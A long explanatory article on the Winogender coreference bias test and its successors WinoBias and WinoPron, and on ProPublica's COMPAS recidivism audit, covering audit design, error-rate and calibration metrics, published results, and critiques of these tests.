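# Winogender and COMPAS: what two single-attribute audits showed about gender and racial bias

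## Audits, coreference and risk scores: the background

The Winogender sentences and ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS are two well-known tests for bias in software, each covering one attribute. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues wrote the Winogender sentences at Johns Hopkins University for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), to test for gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. All three programs they tried gave different answers for some sentences when only the gender of the pronoun changed. In May 2016, four journalists at the investigative newsroom ProPublica (Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu, Lauren Kirchner and Julia Angwin) audited COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, for racial bias. Their main finding, which ProPublica's *Machine Bias* made widely known, was that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as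 future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

### What an audit of software is

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit, from reverse engineering to a simple accuracy check. To review the field, Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, defines an audit more narrowly, as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. "Public" here includes commercial products as well as systems used by police, courts and schools. The COMPAS audit clearly fits this definition. Winogender fits it less well, since Rudinger and colleagues tested off-the-shelf language software rather than a service that makes decisions about people, but the method is recognisably that of an audit.

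The method comes from the social sciences. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored studies in which testers went through the process of looking for a home, to measure how race changed their treatment. Later researchers used written applications instead of testers. In the best-known example, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with fictitious résumés, four to each employer. Some résumés had names like Emily or Greg, and others had names like Lakisha or Jamal. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

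If two job applications differ only in the name, any difference in employers' replies must come from the name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) has since applied this design to software that matches résumés to jobs. Winogender applies it to sentences. It uses minimal pairs, which are two test sentences that differ in only one word, here a pronoun of a different gender. The researcher then checks whether the system's output changes with the pronoun.

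An audit with constructed inputs gives good evidence about causes, but it has two weaknesses. The inputs may differ from what the system meets in ordinary use. The altered detail may also signal more than the researcher intended. An employer may infer social class as well as race from a name, as critics of the résumé studies have argued for years. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, treats most such studies as tests of "blindness", which check whether the decision maker directly uses the sensitive attribute.

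ProPublica's audit was observational. Its reporters collected the scores that COMPAS had already given to real defendants, looked up what those defendants did next, and compared the errors across racial groups. Such a study covers the tool as courts use it, on the people it affects. But groups of real people differ in many ways, so a gap between them has several possible causes. Some outcomes can also be missing. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and a court cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done on release.

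A Winogender-style test of COMPAS that changed only a defendant's race would have found no difference in scores, because race is not an input. But a tool can pass that test and still make more mistakes against one group, because inputs such as employment and past arrests vary with race. Finding out whether this happens requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

A single-axis audit compares groups along one attribute at a time, such as gender or race. An intersectional audit compares subgroups defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women under 25. Winogender is single-axis, and so is ProPublica's study, which compared defendants by race and by gender but never by the two combined.

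### Coreference and the riddle of the surgeon

Rudinger and colleagues open their paper with an old riddle. A man and his son are in a car crash that kills the father and badly injures the boy. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. How can that be?

The surgeon is the boy's mother. Most people reportedly fail to solve the riddle, and psychologists have taken this as a sign of implicit gender bias, since listeners struggle to see the same person as both "mother" and "surgeon".

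Solving the riddle requires coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Readers do this without noticing, but a program has to find the words that mention people or things, then decide which of the other mentions each pronoun refers to. Grammar, number and gender all help. "They" rarely refers to one named man, and in a sentence about Mary and John, "she" almost certainly refers to Mary.

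English nouns like "surgeon" have no grammatical gender, so many coreference programs have relied on statistics about gender instead. One widely shared resource lists English nouns with counts of how often each appears as male or female in a large body of web news, and only 9.2% of its mentions of "doctor" are female. A program that relies on such counts is less likely to link "she" to a doctor, even when no other reading of the sentence makes sense. Rudinger and colleagues give an example in which a Stanford University program linked "the surgeon" to a male pronoun and a neutral one but not to a female one.

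One invented minimal pair is "The electrician billed the customer because she had finished the job" and the same sentence with "he". In both, the pronoun clearly refers to the electrician. If a program picks the electrician for "he" and the customer for "she", the pronoun's gender caused the mistake, because nothing else in the sentence changed.

### What COMPAS is

A recidivism risk score is a number that ranks or estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, compares the method to car insurance in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). An insurer gathers data on many drivers, finds which characteristics are associated with accidents, and sets a new customer's premium accordingly. Criminal justice agencies in the United States use risk scores when they decide on bail, supervision during probation and parole, and, in some states, sentences.

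Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, founded Northpointe in 1989 with Dave Wells, the head of a corrections programme in Michigan. The first version of their product, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), dates from 1998. In 2011 they sold the company to Constellation Software, a conglomerate in Toronto. Northpointe is now called equivant, but it still uses the old name for the Northpointe Suite, a package that includes the module covered in its *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019).

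COMPAS scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions cover past arrests, whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and how often the defendant got into fights at school. None is about race, but Brennan conceded to ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. The company keeps the exact calculation secret, so outsiders can compare the scores with what happened later but cannot see which answers drive a given score.

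COMPAS produces several scores. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica did its work, each received at least three: risk of recidivism, risk of violence and risk of failing to appear in court. The arguments about bias have mostly concerned the general recidivism score, which takes shape in three steps:

1. A formula turns the defendant's answers and record into a raw number. In the data that Northpointe published in 2012, the raw numbers ran from −2.84 to 1.87.
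2. The software compares that number with those of a "norm group" of other offenders and reports which tenth of the group it falls in, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). In Northpointe's composite norm group of 7,381 people, a raw number of 0.1 lands in the seventh tenth, so the defendant gets a 7.
3. The score falls into one of three bands: low for 1 to 4, medium for 5 to 7, high for 8 to 10.

A score of 7 thus means that the defendant ranks above roughly 60% of the norm group. A judge could easily mistake this for a 70% chance of reoffending. In a 2012 study of probationers by New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, 9.1% of people who scored 1 had a new arrest, compared with 32.7% of those in the medium band and 64.1% of those who scored 10.

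The ranking also depends on the choice of norm group. Northpointe warns that a low violence score may not mean low risk if the norm group consists of very violent offenders. By default the software ranks women against women and men against men, so a man and a woman who give identical answers can receive different scores. The guide lists no norm groups by race.

To count mistakes, ProPublica had to turn this ten-point scale into a yes-or-no prediction. It treated every score from 5 to 10, the medium and high bands, as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, both bands draw more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. "Higher risk" has the same meaning below.

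### Counting right and wrong predictions

A table with four cells compares predictions with outcomes. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, a tool labels 50 higher risk and 50 low risk. All 100 are free for the next two years, during which 40 are arrested again and 60 are not.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 50 |
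| Low risk | 10 (false negatives) | 40 (true negatives) | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

"Positive" means only that the tool predicted reoffending. The tool's predictions were correct for 70 people (30 true positives and 40 true negatives) and wrong for 30. The same table gives four more quantities.

The **base rate** is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 40 out of 100, or 40%.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool labelled higher risk. The tool flagged 20 of the 60 people who had no new arrest, a rate of 33%.

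The **false negative rate** is the share labelled low risk among people who did reoffend: 10 out of 40, or 25%.

The **positive predictive value** is the share who reoffended among people labelled higher risk: 30 out of 50, or 60%.

The 20 false positives are 33% of the 60 people who did not reoffend and 40% of the 50 people labeled higher-risk. The first figure is the false positive rate, and the second is 100% minus the predictive value of 60%. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge sees only the label and will want to know how often it is right. Much of the dispute over COMPAS is about which denominator to use. ProPublica based its case on false positive and false negative rates, and the company replied with predictive value in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*.

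In the COMPAS data, "reoffending" means being arrested again within two years, which is not the same as committing another crime. Police who patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will make more arrests there for the same behaviour. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, argue on this ground that the difference in base rates between Black and white defendants does not reflect true rates of offending. If they are right, every figure in the table is affected, because each was calculated using arrests as the measure of reoffending.

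An auditor checking for bias draws up one such table for each group and compares them. If the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, the tool has **error-rate balance**. If they have the same positive predictive value, it has **predictive parity**.

**Calibration** is similar to predictive parity but stricter. It holds when each score corresponds to the same observed rate of the outcome in every group. For example, if half the white defendants who score 5 are arrested again, half the Black defendants who score 5 are too. Some writers also call predictive parity "calibration", which has caused confusion because a tool can have one without the other.

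The "higher risk" label can have different predictive values in two groups even when each score corresponds to the same rate of new arrests in both. Suppose that in both groups, 50% of people who score 5 and 80% of people who score 9 are arrested again. Each group has 50 people labeled higher risk, all of whom score either 5 or 9. In the first group, 40 people score 5 and 10 score 9, so 28 (20 + 8) are arrested again, a predictive value of 56%. In the second group, 10 people score 5 and 40 score 9, so 37 (5 + 32) are arrested again, a predictive value of 74%.

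## The Winogender sentences and what they showed in 2018

Rudinger and colleagues wrote their own test cases and fixed the correct answer to each one in advance, so they didn't have to look up outcomes as ProPublica's reporters did. Their results describe three programs as they stood in 2018, and newer systems have since overtaken all three.

### How the sentences work

Rudinger and colleagues based the test on the Winograd schema, a 2011 format in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things mentioned earlier, and a reader needs some grasp of the situation to tell which. Such sentences are easy for people but were hard for programs of the time. For their own sentences, Rudinger and colleagues cared less about difficulty than about making the meaning as clear as possible to a human reader and keeping it the same whatever the pronoun's gender.

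Each sentence mentions a worker by occupation ("the paramedic") and one other person, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of the two. Rudinger and colleagues used 60 one-word occupations. Most came from earlier research on bias in word statistics, and they added doctor, firefighter and secretary themselves. For all 60, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of workers who are women. They built the test set in three steps:

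1. For each occupation they wrote two templates, one in which the pronoun refers to the worker and one in which it refers to the other person. That makes 120 templates.
2. They made two versions of each template, one with a specific second person ("the passenger") and one with just "someone". That makes 240.
3. They filled each version with a female, a male and a neutral pronoun, for a total of 720 sentences.

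Twelve of the 720 Winogender sentences are about a paramedic. Each begins with the paramedic performing CPR on another person, followed by "even though", a pronoun and one of two endings.

| Other person | Words after "she", "he" or "they" | Who the pronoun refers to |
|---|---|---|
| the passenger | knew it was too late | the paramedic |
| the passenger | was (or were) already dead | the passenger |
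| someone | knew it was too late | the paramedic |
| someone | was (or were) already dead | the person receiving CPR |

A dead person cannot perform CPR, and the person performing it is the one likely to know that it is too late. The ending therefore shows whom the pronoun refers to, and swapping "he" for "she" does not change the reasoning. *Winogender Schemas*, the public repository for the data (Rudinger, 2018), gives another example, in which a nurse tells a patient that something will happen in an hour. The pronoun refers to the nurse in "her shift would be ending" and to the patient in "her blood would be drawn".

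Because every occupation has both kinds of ending, a program that always picked the worker would be right exactly half the time. Some sentences use "someone" because a word like "passenger" or "child" may have gender associations, while "someone" has almost none. Each occupation has as many sentences with "she" as with "he", so a program that read them all correctly would link both pronouns to the paramedic equally often, regardless of how many real paramedics are women.

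Rudinger and colleagues then checked that other people read the sentences as they did. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each sentence. Of the 7,200 judgments, 94.9% matched the intended answer, and on 718 of the 720 sentences a majority of the ten workers chose it. The two exceptions both contained "they", so neither affects any comparison of "she" with "he". Each task also included five of the original Winograd sentences, intended for weeding out careless workers. Rudinger and colleagues dropped this check when agreement on the Winograd sentences, at 86.5%, was lower than on the Winogender sentences.

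This check matters because a program's mistakes might have come from badly written sentences if people had also stumbled over the female pronouns. They did not, so a program that changes its answer when "he" becomes "she" is reacting to something that human readers rightly ignore.

### Three programs and one list of nouns

The three programs come from successive generations of coreference research. *Stanford's Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System at the CoNLL-2011 Shared Task* (Lee, Peirsman and colleagues, 2011) describes the oldest, which won a research competition that year using hand-written rules and no training. The program first collects the noun phrases and pronouns in a text and records properties of each, including gender and number. It then applies a fixed series of rules, or "sieves", from the most reliable to the least. One of the first links phrases with identical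 wording, and the last handles pronouns. A Winogender sentence repeats no phrases, so the earlier sieves have little to work on. The pronoun sieve makes the decision, and it can rule out a candidate based on the gender recorded at the start.

The statistical program, from the University of California, Berkeley, has no rule about gender. Durrett and Klein (2013), in *Easy Victories and Uphill Battles in Coreference Resolution*, trained it on documents in which people had marked the correct links. For each pronoun, the program scores every earlier phrase, plus the option of no link, by adding up learned weights for simple features, such as the phrase's main word, the words next to it and its distance from the pronoun. The probability of each option is proportional to *e* raised to its score.

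Gender affects the result because the program also combines each feature with the pronoun. There is one weight for "the main word is *nurse*" and another for "the main word is *nurse* and the pronoun is *she*". If most nurses in the training documents are women, the combined weight rises. The program uses a word as a feature only if it occurs at least 20 times in training. An occupation that barely passes that threshold may have appeared with "he" nearly every time, and Rudinger and colleagues warn that a model can become overconfident from so few examples.

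Clark and Manning (2016) described the basic mechanism of the neural program in *Improving Coreference Resolution by Learning Entity-Level Distributed Representations*. A network scores how well each earlier phrase fits the pronoun, and the program links the pronoun to the phrase with the highest score. Rudinger and colleagues tested a later version by the same two researchers. According to *Anaphora and Coreference Resolution* (2018), a review of the field, that version replaced hand-set penalties for different kinds of mistake with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network based on the rewards its decisions earn. Networks of this type often take in words as embeddings, lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text, and other researchers had already found gender bias in embeddings.

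All three programs also drew on the noun list behind the 9.2% figure for "doctor". Bergsma and Lin (2006), in *Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution*, compiled it automatically from 85 GB of web news. They began by looking for sentence patterns whose two ends usually refer to the same person. For each pattern they counted how often the two ends held matching pronouns ("he needs his friend") and how often they held mismatched ones ("he needs her friend"):

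C = matching ÷ (matching + mismatched)

In a pattern with a high C, such as "X needs Y's friend", X and Y are probably the same person. "X needs Y's support" has a low C, since people rarely need their own support. Bergsma and Lin then counted which pronouns appeared with each of more than three million nouns in the high-C patterns. "President" came out as 94.1% masculine and 3.0% feminine, with the rest neuter or plural. The method makes mistakes, such as rating "wife" 9.9% masculine.

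### What changed with the pronoun

The test contains 240 minimal pairs with "she" in one sentence and "he" in the other. A program that ignored gender would resolve both sentences in a pair the same way. The rule-based program resolved 68% of the pairs differently, the statistical program 28%, and the neural program 13%.

Rudinger and colleagues also counted how often each program linked each pronoun to the worker. The correct figure in every cell of this table is 50%.

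| Pronoun linked to the worker | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 72% | 71% | 87% |
| Female | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| Neutral | 1% | 50% | 36% |

All three programs linked male pronouns to the worker more often than female pronouns. The programs often linked "they" to neither person, and Rudinger and colleagues suggest this may be because the word can be singular or plural.

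For the statistical program, the totals for "he" and "she" differ by only 8 points, yet 28% of its answers changed. Many of the changes must therefore have cancelled out, with "she" favoured for some occupations and "he" for others, or else have involved only the other person. To see this, Rudinger and colleagues gave each occupation a score from −100 to 100:

score = (% of female pronouns linked to the occupation) − (% of male pronouns linked to the occupation)

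A score of 100 means that the program linked every female pronoun to the occupation and no male one, and −100 means the reverse. The paramedic has four sentences with "she" and four with "he". If a program links "he" to the paramedic in three of the four sentences and "she" in one of the four, its score is 25 − 75 = −50. A program that linked all eight pronouns correctly would get 50 − 50 = 0, but so would a program that picked the paramedic every time (100 − 100). A score of zero is therefore evidence of equal treatment but not of accuracy. Since every occupation has the same number of sentences, the average score is the gap between the female and male rows in the table, which is −43 for the rule-based program, −8 for the statistical one and −7 for the neural one.

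Across the 60 occupations, the scores rose with the share of women in each occupation. Their correlation with the employment statistics was 0.55 for the rule-based program and 0.31 for both the statistical and neural programs. Their correlation with the noun list was higher, at 0.87 for the rule-based program, 0.46 for the statistical and 0.35 for the neural. The rule-based program's close match to the noun list is expected, because the program looks up a noun's gender and then applies fixed rules. The neural program's scores were much less closely related to either measure, and employment shares account for only about a tenth of their variation.

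### Accuracy when the stereotype points the wrong way

Rudinger and colleagues called a sentence a "gotcha" if a stereotype would lead a program to the wrong answer. In one example, a librarian helps a child choose a book because "he liked to encourage reading". "He" is the librarian, but most librarians are women. A sentence with "she" is a gotcha if "she" refers to a worker in a mostly male occupation, or to the other person when the worker's occupation is mostly female. The reverse is true for "he". Half of the sentences with each pronoun are therefore gotchas, 120 each.

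| Correct answers | "She", ordinary | "She", gotcha | "He", ordinary | "He", gotcha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 38.3% | 10.0% | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| Statistical | 50.8% | 45.8% | 61.7% | 40.0% |
| Neural | 50.8% | 36.7% | 49.2% | 46.7% |

All three programs did worse on gotchas, with both pronouns. The rule-based program got only 12 of the 120 "she" gotchas right. The drop ranged from 2.5 points for the neural program with "he" to 28 points for the rule-based program with "she".

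Always picking the worker would be right 50% of the time, and no program did much better. Averaged over ordinary sentences and gotchas, the neural program was right on 44% of sentences with "she" and 48% of those with "he", while agreement among people was 94.9%. The neural program's answers rarely changed with the pronoun's gender, but this was largely because it linked most pronouns of either gender to the worker, rather than because it understood the sentences.

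The neural program did better than the rule-based one on ordinary documents. Stanford NLP's documentation page, *Coreference Resolution*, lists F1 scores of 60.0 for the neural program and 49.5 for the rule-based program on a standard benchmark. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a program's links that are right with the share of the right links that it finds. Later systems did much better on the Winogender sentences. *WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reports F1 scores of up to 97.5 on the original set and also identifies faults in that set.

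### "Manager", from 38.5% to none

The example of managers shows how a workplace imbalance can grow in a program's output. According to the employment statistics that Rudinger and colleagues used, 38.5% of managers in the United States were women, but only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" in the noun list were female. None of the three programs linked a female pronoun to the manager.

Women's share of managers drops from 38.5% in the workforce to 5.18% in the list because the news articles mention male managers disproportionately often. The same holds for most of the other occupations. Female percentages in the list correlate with those in employment (0.67) but are systematically lower, so a program could reproduce the list perfectly and still understate the share of women in most jobs.

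The drop from 5.18% to zero happens in the program, which has to link "she" to either the manager or the customer. If "she" is a slightly worse match for "manager" in every sentence, the program picks the customer every time. Rudinger and colleagues call this sequential amplification, because each stage inherits the imbalance of the one before and adds to it.

"Manager" is an extreme case, since the neural program linked 80% of all female pronouns to the worker. Only four sentences pair "she" with a manager, so each program's zero is based on four answers. The 38.5% is a point of comparison rather than a target, because "she" is the manager in two of the four sentences, and a correct program would have made the link in both even if women held only 1% of management jobs.

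### WinoBias and the attempt to repair the programs

Correlations cannot show whether the noun list caused the bias or merely resembled it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), working independently and publishing at the same time, came closer to an answer by changing the programs and testing them again. Their paper, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*, introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences written around 40 occupations.

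Every WinoBias sentence contains two occupations, whereas a Winogender sentence has one. In the invented example "The lawyer thanked the receptionist because she had found the missing file", "she" refers to the receptionist. Because 90% of receptionists are women, the correct answer matches the stereotype. With "he", the correct answer is still the receptionist but goes against the stereotype. Zhao and colleagues call these two conditions pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical, and a program passes their test if it is equally accurate in both.

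Sentences like that one, called Type 1 in WinoBias, require some knowledge of the world. In Type 2 sentences, grammar alone determines the answer. In the invented example "The developer met the librarian and then thanked her for the book", "her" cannot refer to the developer, because that would require "herself". Zhao and colleagues expected programs to do better on Type 2. Unlike Rudinger and colleagues, they had no outside readers check the sentences and left out neutral pronouns.

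Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier version of Stanford's rule-based program, the same statistical program from Berkeley that Rudinger and colleagues used, and a different neural program, from the University of Washington. On average, F1 on WinoBias was 21.1 points higher in the pro-stereotypical condition. The rule-based program was again the most biased, but the neural program came second and the statistical one last, unlike on Winogender. The rankings may differ because the neural programs were different, and because Winogender measures changed answers while WinoBias measures a gap in accuracy.

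Zhao and colleagues then tried three repairs, retraining the programs each time:

- **Anonymised names.** They replaced names in the training documents with codes such as "E1", so that a first name no longer gave away a person's gender.
- **Gender-swapped data.** They added a copy of the training documents in which "she" became "he", "mother" became "father", and so on. In the originals, more than 80% of the people or things referred to by a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title.
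- **Balanced resources.** For the neural program they swapped the usual embeddings for a version that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. For the statistical program they set the male and female counts equal for every entry in Bergsma and Lin's list.

The rule-based program has no training stage, so they left it unchanged. The table gives F1 on the final test sentences before and after applying all three repairs together.

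| Program | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, original | 74.9 | 47.7 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| Neural, repaired | 62.4 | 60.3 | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| Statistical, original | 62.9 | 58.3 | 68.5 | 57.8 |
| Statistical, repaired | 62.2 | 60.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Rule-based, original | 72.0 | 37.5 | 47.8 | 26.6 |

The repairs nearly closed the gaps, and no significant difference remained in either retrained program. F1 on ordinary documents fell slightly, from 67.2 to 66.5 for the neural program and from 64.0 to 63.6 for the statistical one.

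On Type 1 sentences, however, the repaired neural program was no better overall, averaging 61.3 over the two conditions both before and after the repairs. Its score fell about 12 points on sentences that matched the stereotype and rose about as much on sentences that contradicted it. A good part of its original score on pro-stereotypical sentences had come from the stereotype, and the repairs removed that advantage without improving its use of the rest of the sentence.

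Testing the repairs separately, on the half of the sentences set aside for development, helps show what caused the bias. With anonymised names alone, the statistical program still had a gap of 9.1 points on Type 1 sentences. Balancing the noun list as well cut the gap to 0.2, while adding gender-swapped data instead cut it only to 7.7. The list was therefore the main source of this program's bias on these sentences, which fits the correlation Rudinger and colleagues found. The neural program's bias had more than one source. Its gap fell from 21.3 points to 7.9 with the altered embeddings, to 5.9 with the swapped data, and to 1.1 with both.

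Later work on the same sentences supports the focus on explicit links between words and gender. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) compared further repairs and found that methods aimed at direct bias narrowed the WinoBias gap more than methods aimed at indirect bias. It also added a new set of sentences to test for hidden, second-order bias.

To see how much the bias mattered on ordinary text, Zhao and colleagues also ran the programs on anonymised news and other documents, both as written and with the genders reversed. Reversing the genders lowered the neural program's F1 from 66.4 to 65.9 and the statistical program's from 61.3 to 60.3. The effect was small because ordinary documents usually contain other clues about who a pronoun refers to. A 21-point gap on deliberately difficult sentences therefore shows that the programs relied on gender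 when other clues were missing, but it doesn't estimate how often such mistakes happened in everyday use.

### What a clean result would leave open

Rudinger and colleagues say that their test can show gender bias but cannot rule it out. They describe its positive predictive value as high and its negative predictive value as low, where "positive" means that the test has found bias. If a program changes its answers with the pronoun, it is sensitive to gender in a way it should not be. A program that passes may still be biased in ways the sentences do not cover, since they cover only occupations, and only in English. It could treat all 60 occupations evenly and still be biased on sentences about sports, parenting or crime. Zhao and colleagues give the same warning about WinoBias.

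The test is also limited to two gender values, or three where Rudinger and colleagues could include "they", because the employment figures and the noun list did not support finer categories.

Rudinger and colleagues regard human judgment as a minimum standard for a fair program, not the final one. The Mechanical Turk check showed that people could answer these particular sentences without being misled by gender, but people have implicit biases of their own, and a program that did no better than people would probably fail the surgeon riddle too.

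## Whether Winogender measures gender bias, and its use on language models

By 2024 researchers had translated the Winogender sentences into other languages, turned them into a test of logical inference and used them to look for bias in language models. Gautam and colleagues then re-examined the original 120 templates and found enough problems that they wrote a replacement, WinoPron.

### Faults in the original sentences

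English pronouns change form with their role in the sentence, as with "he" (subject), "him" (object) and "his" (possessive). Of the 120 templates, 89 use a subject pronoun, 27 a possessive and only 4 an object pronoun, but Rudinger and colleagues counted them all together. Their figures for female pronouns therefore mostly reflect "she" and give almost no evidence about "her" as an object.

The two templates for an occupation should have the same wording up to the pronoun, so that only the ending shows whom the pronoun refers to. Some pairs break this rule. In one counsellor template, the counsellor tells the patient about a professional duty to report certain things. In the other, the patient tells the counsellor about past substance abuse. Both pronouns refer to the person named first, so a program that always picked that person would get the pair right without using the endings.

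Singular "they" is another problem. In 17% of the templates, the verb has to change with the pronoun ("he was", "they were"), so the sentences differ in more than one word.

WinoPron keeps most of the original occupations and their partners but has two templates per occupation for each grammatical form of the pronoun, 360 in all. Each template takes "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun, which makes 1,440 sentences. Gautam and colleagues chose verbs that work with all four pronouns and checked automatically that paired sentences are identical up to the pronoun. They threw out ambiguous drafts. If an adviser and a student discuss "their future", for example, the future may belong to one of them or to both. Another annotator then judged that every sentence was grammatical and that 98.2% had only the intended reading.

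They ran nine systems on the old and new sets. LingMess and CAW-coref are specialised coreference programs. SpanBERT is a language model with extra training in coreference, and Flan-T5 is a general model that follows written instructions. The scores are F1.

| System | Points lost on the new set | WinoPron | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 21.1 | 64.4 | 85.5 |
| CAW-coref | 14.0 | 67.3 | 81.3 |
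| SpanBERT, large | 11.9 | 70.1 | 82.0 |
| Flan-T5, large | 11.2 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| SpanBERT, base | 10.2 | 61.6 | 71.8 |
| Flan-T5, XXL | 8.7 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| Flan-T5, XL | 8.4 | 89.0 | 97.4 |
| Flan-T5, base | 4.2 | 62.4 | 66.6 |
| Flan-T5, small | 0.6 | 51.6 | 52.2 |

Every system did worse on WinoPron than on Winogender, by 10 points on average. Some of this drop reflects WinoPron's harder material, not just how much Winogender overstated the systems' performance. LingMess got almost nothing right with "xe", and every system had difficulty with object pronouns. Flan-T5 XL was right on 94.3% of sentences with subject pronouns, 89.3% with possessives and 81.9% with object pronouns. Gautam and colleagues suspect that object pronouns are harder partly because they are less common in training data, since "him" occurs about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training collections.

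### Telling bias from plain error

The more basic problem is that a program that cannot do the task will sometimes give different answers for "he" and "she" by accident. In 2018, none of the three programs got much more than half of the sentences right.

A program that ignored gender and picked between the two answers at random for each sentence would change its answer in about half of the pairs, while one that always picked the worker would never change it. Judged only by changed answers, the random program would look far more biased than the neural program of 2018, which changed its answer in 13% of pairs.

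Rudinger and colleagues had other evidence. Random guessing would not make occupation scores rise with women's share of each job, or accuracy fall on sentences where a stereotype misleads. The rule-based program showed both patterns strongly, so its bias is hard to doubt. The neural program's scores followed employment much less closely, and the evidence that it is biased is weaker.

According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of this family of tests, Winogender is meant to help analyse models for gender bias, not to measure performance, because its data are highly skewed. In practice the two are hard to separate, since a bias figure means little without knowing how often the model is right. *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large new set of Winograd-type problems, measures bias as the drop in accuracy from ordinary sentences to gotchas, taken separately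 for "she" and "he". Ideally, accuracy is high and doesn't drop for either pronoun. The neural program of 2018 had only a small drop with "he", but it was wrong on more than half of the "he" sentences, so the small drop doesn't count in its favour. Accuracy was less of a problem by 2019. RoBERTa, a language model, reached very high accuracy on Winogender after training on either of two pronoun sets, and its gender gap was smaller after training on WinoGrande than after training on an older set called DPR.

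Gautam and colleagues tried to separate error from bias one template pair at a time:

1. Keep the pairs in which the system links the pronoun to one of the two people, rightly or wrongly.
2. Of those, keep the pairs in which it gets both sentences right with at least one pronoun. This is the evidence that it can do the task.
3. Look for other pronouns with which it fails the same pair. If it links the pronoun to the worker both times, the bias is positive. If it links the pronoun to the other person both times, the bias is negative.
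4. For each pronoun, report the biased cases as a share of the pairs that remain.

Suppose a system resolves both of the counsellor's sentences correctly with "he" but picks the patient both times with "she". It can evidently tell the two endings apart, so its failure with "she" counts as a negative bias between "she" and the counsellor.

The method is a clear improvement, but it needs a system that resolves pronouns reasonably well. A system that guessed would get both sentences of a pair right 25% of the time for a given pronoun. With four pronouns, it would do so for at least one of them on about 68% of pairs (1 − 0.75⁴), and many of its random failures would then look like bias. This is a concern for the two SpanBERT models, the only systems to which Gautam and colleagues applied the method. For a given pronoun, the base model got both sentences right in 24.3% of pairs, about what guessing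 would give, and the large model in 41.2%. The best of the nine systems, Flan-T5 XL, reached only 51.4%. Gautam and colleagues point out that a low figure may itself come from bias, because a system that always links a pronoun to the same person gets one sentence of every pair right and never both.

Their most surprising result is that a model's biases could differ widely between forms of the same pronoun. They listed the occupations a model was biased towards for each form, then compared two forms by dividing the number of occupations on both lists by the number on either. The result, called the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. In the large SpanBERT model it was 0.22 for "him" and "his", 0.10 for "he" and "him", and zero for "she" and the object form of "her". The base model over-linked "them" to the manager and under-linked "their". Some biases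 did hold across forms. For example, the large model under-linked "he", "him" and "his" to the secretary.

If this is right, a Winogender score, which comes mostly from subject pronouns, is a poor guide to how a model treats "him" or "his". But the three pronoun forms necessarily appear in different sentences, and each form has only one pair of templates per occupation, so a difference between "him" and "his" may come partly from the surrounding wording. Gautam and colleagues warn that language models are sensitive to small changes in such templates.

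### Pronouns as a stand-in for gender

Winogender contains pronouns, not people. Rudinger and colleagues treated "she" as a sign of a woman when they compared their results with women's share of each occupation. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, object to equating the two, and distinguish several things that "gender" can mean in language:

- **Grammatical gender** sorts nouns into classes, as French and Spanish do. English is generally thought to have none.
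- **Lexical gender** is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs".
- **Referential gender** is what a speaker marks when referring to a particular person, for example by choosing "she".
- **Social gender** covers the roles and expectations that other people attach to someone. Many listeners who hear "my cousin is a librarian" will assume that the cousin is a woman.

None of these corresponds exactly to another. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" off it. Some people use "they" or "xe", and for others the right pronoun changes over time. A writer may also use the wrong pronoun.

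Cao and Daumé connect this to practical harm. A program that extracts information from résumés may miss the earlier jobs of a candidate who has transitioned and changed his pronouns, if it assumes that "she" and "he" can never refer to the same person. A grammar checker may repeatedly mark errors when someone writes about themselves in the third person. Winogender would detect neither problem, because it tests occupations and never refers to one person with different pronouns.

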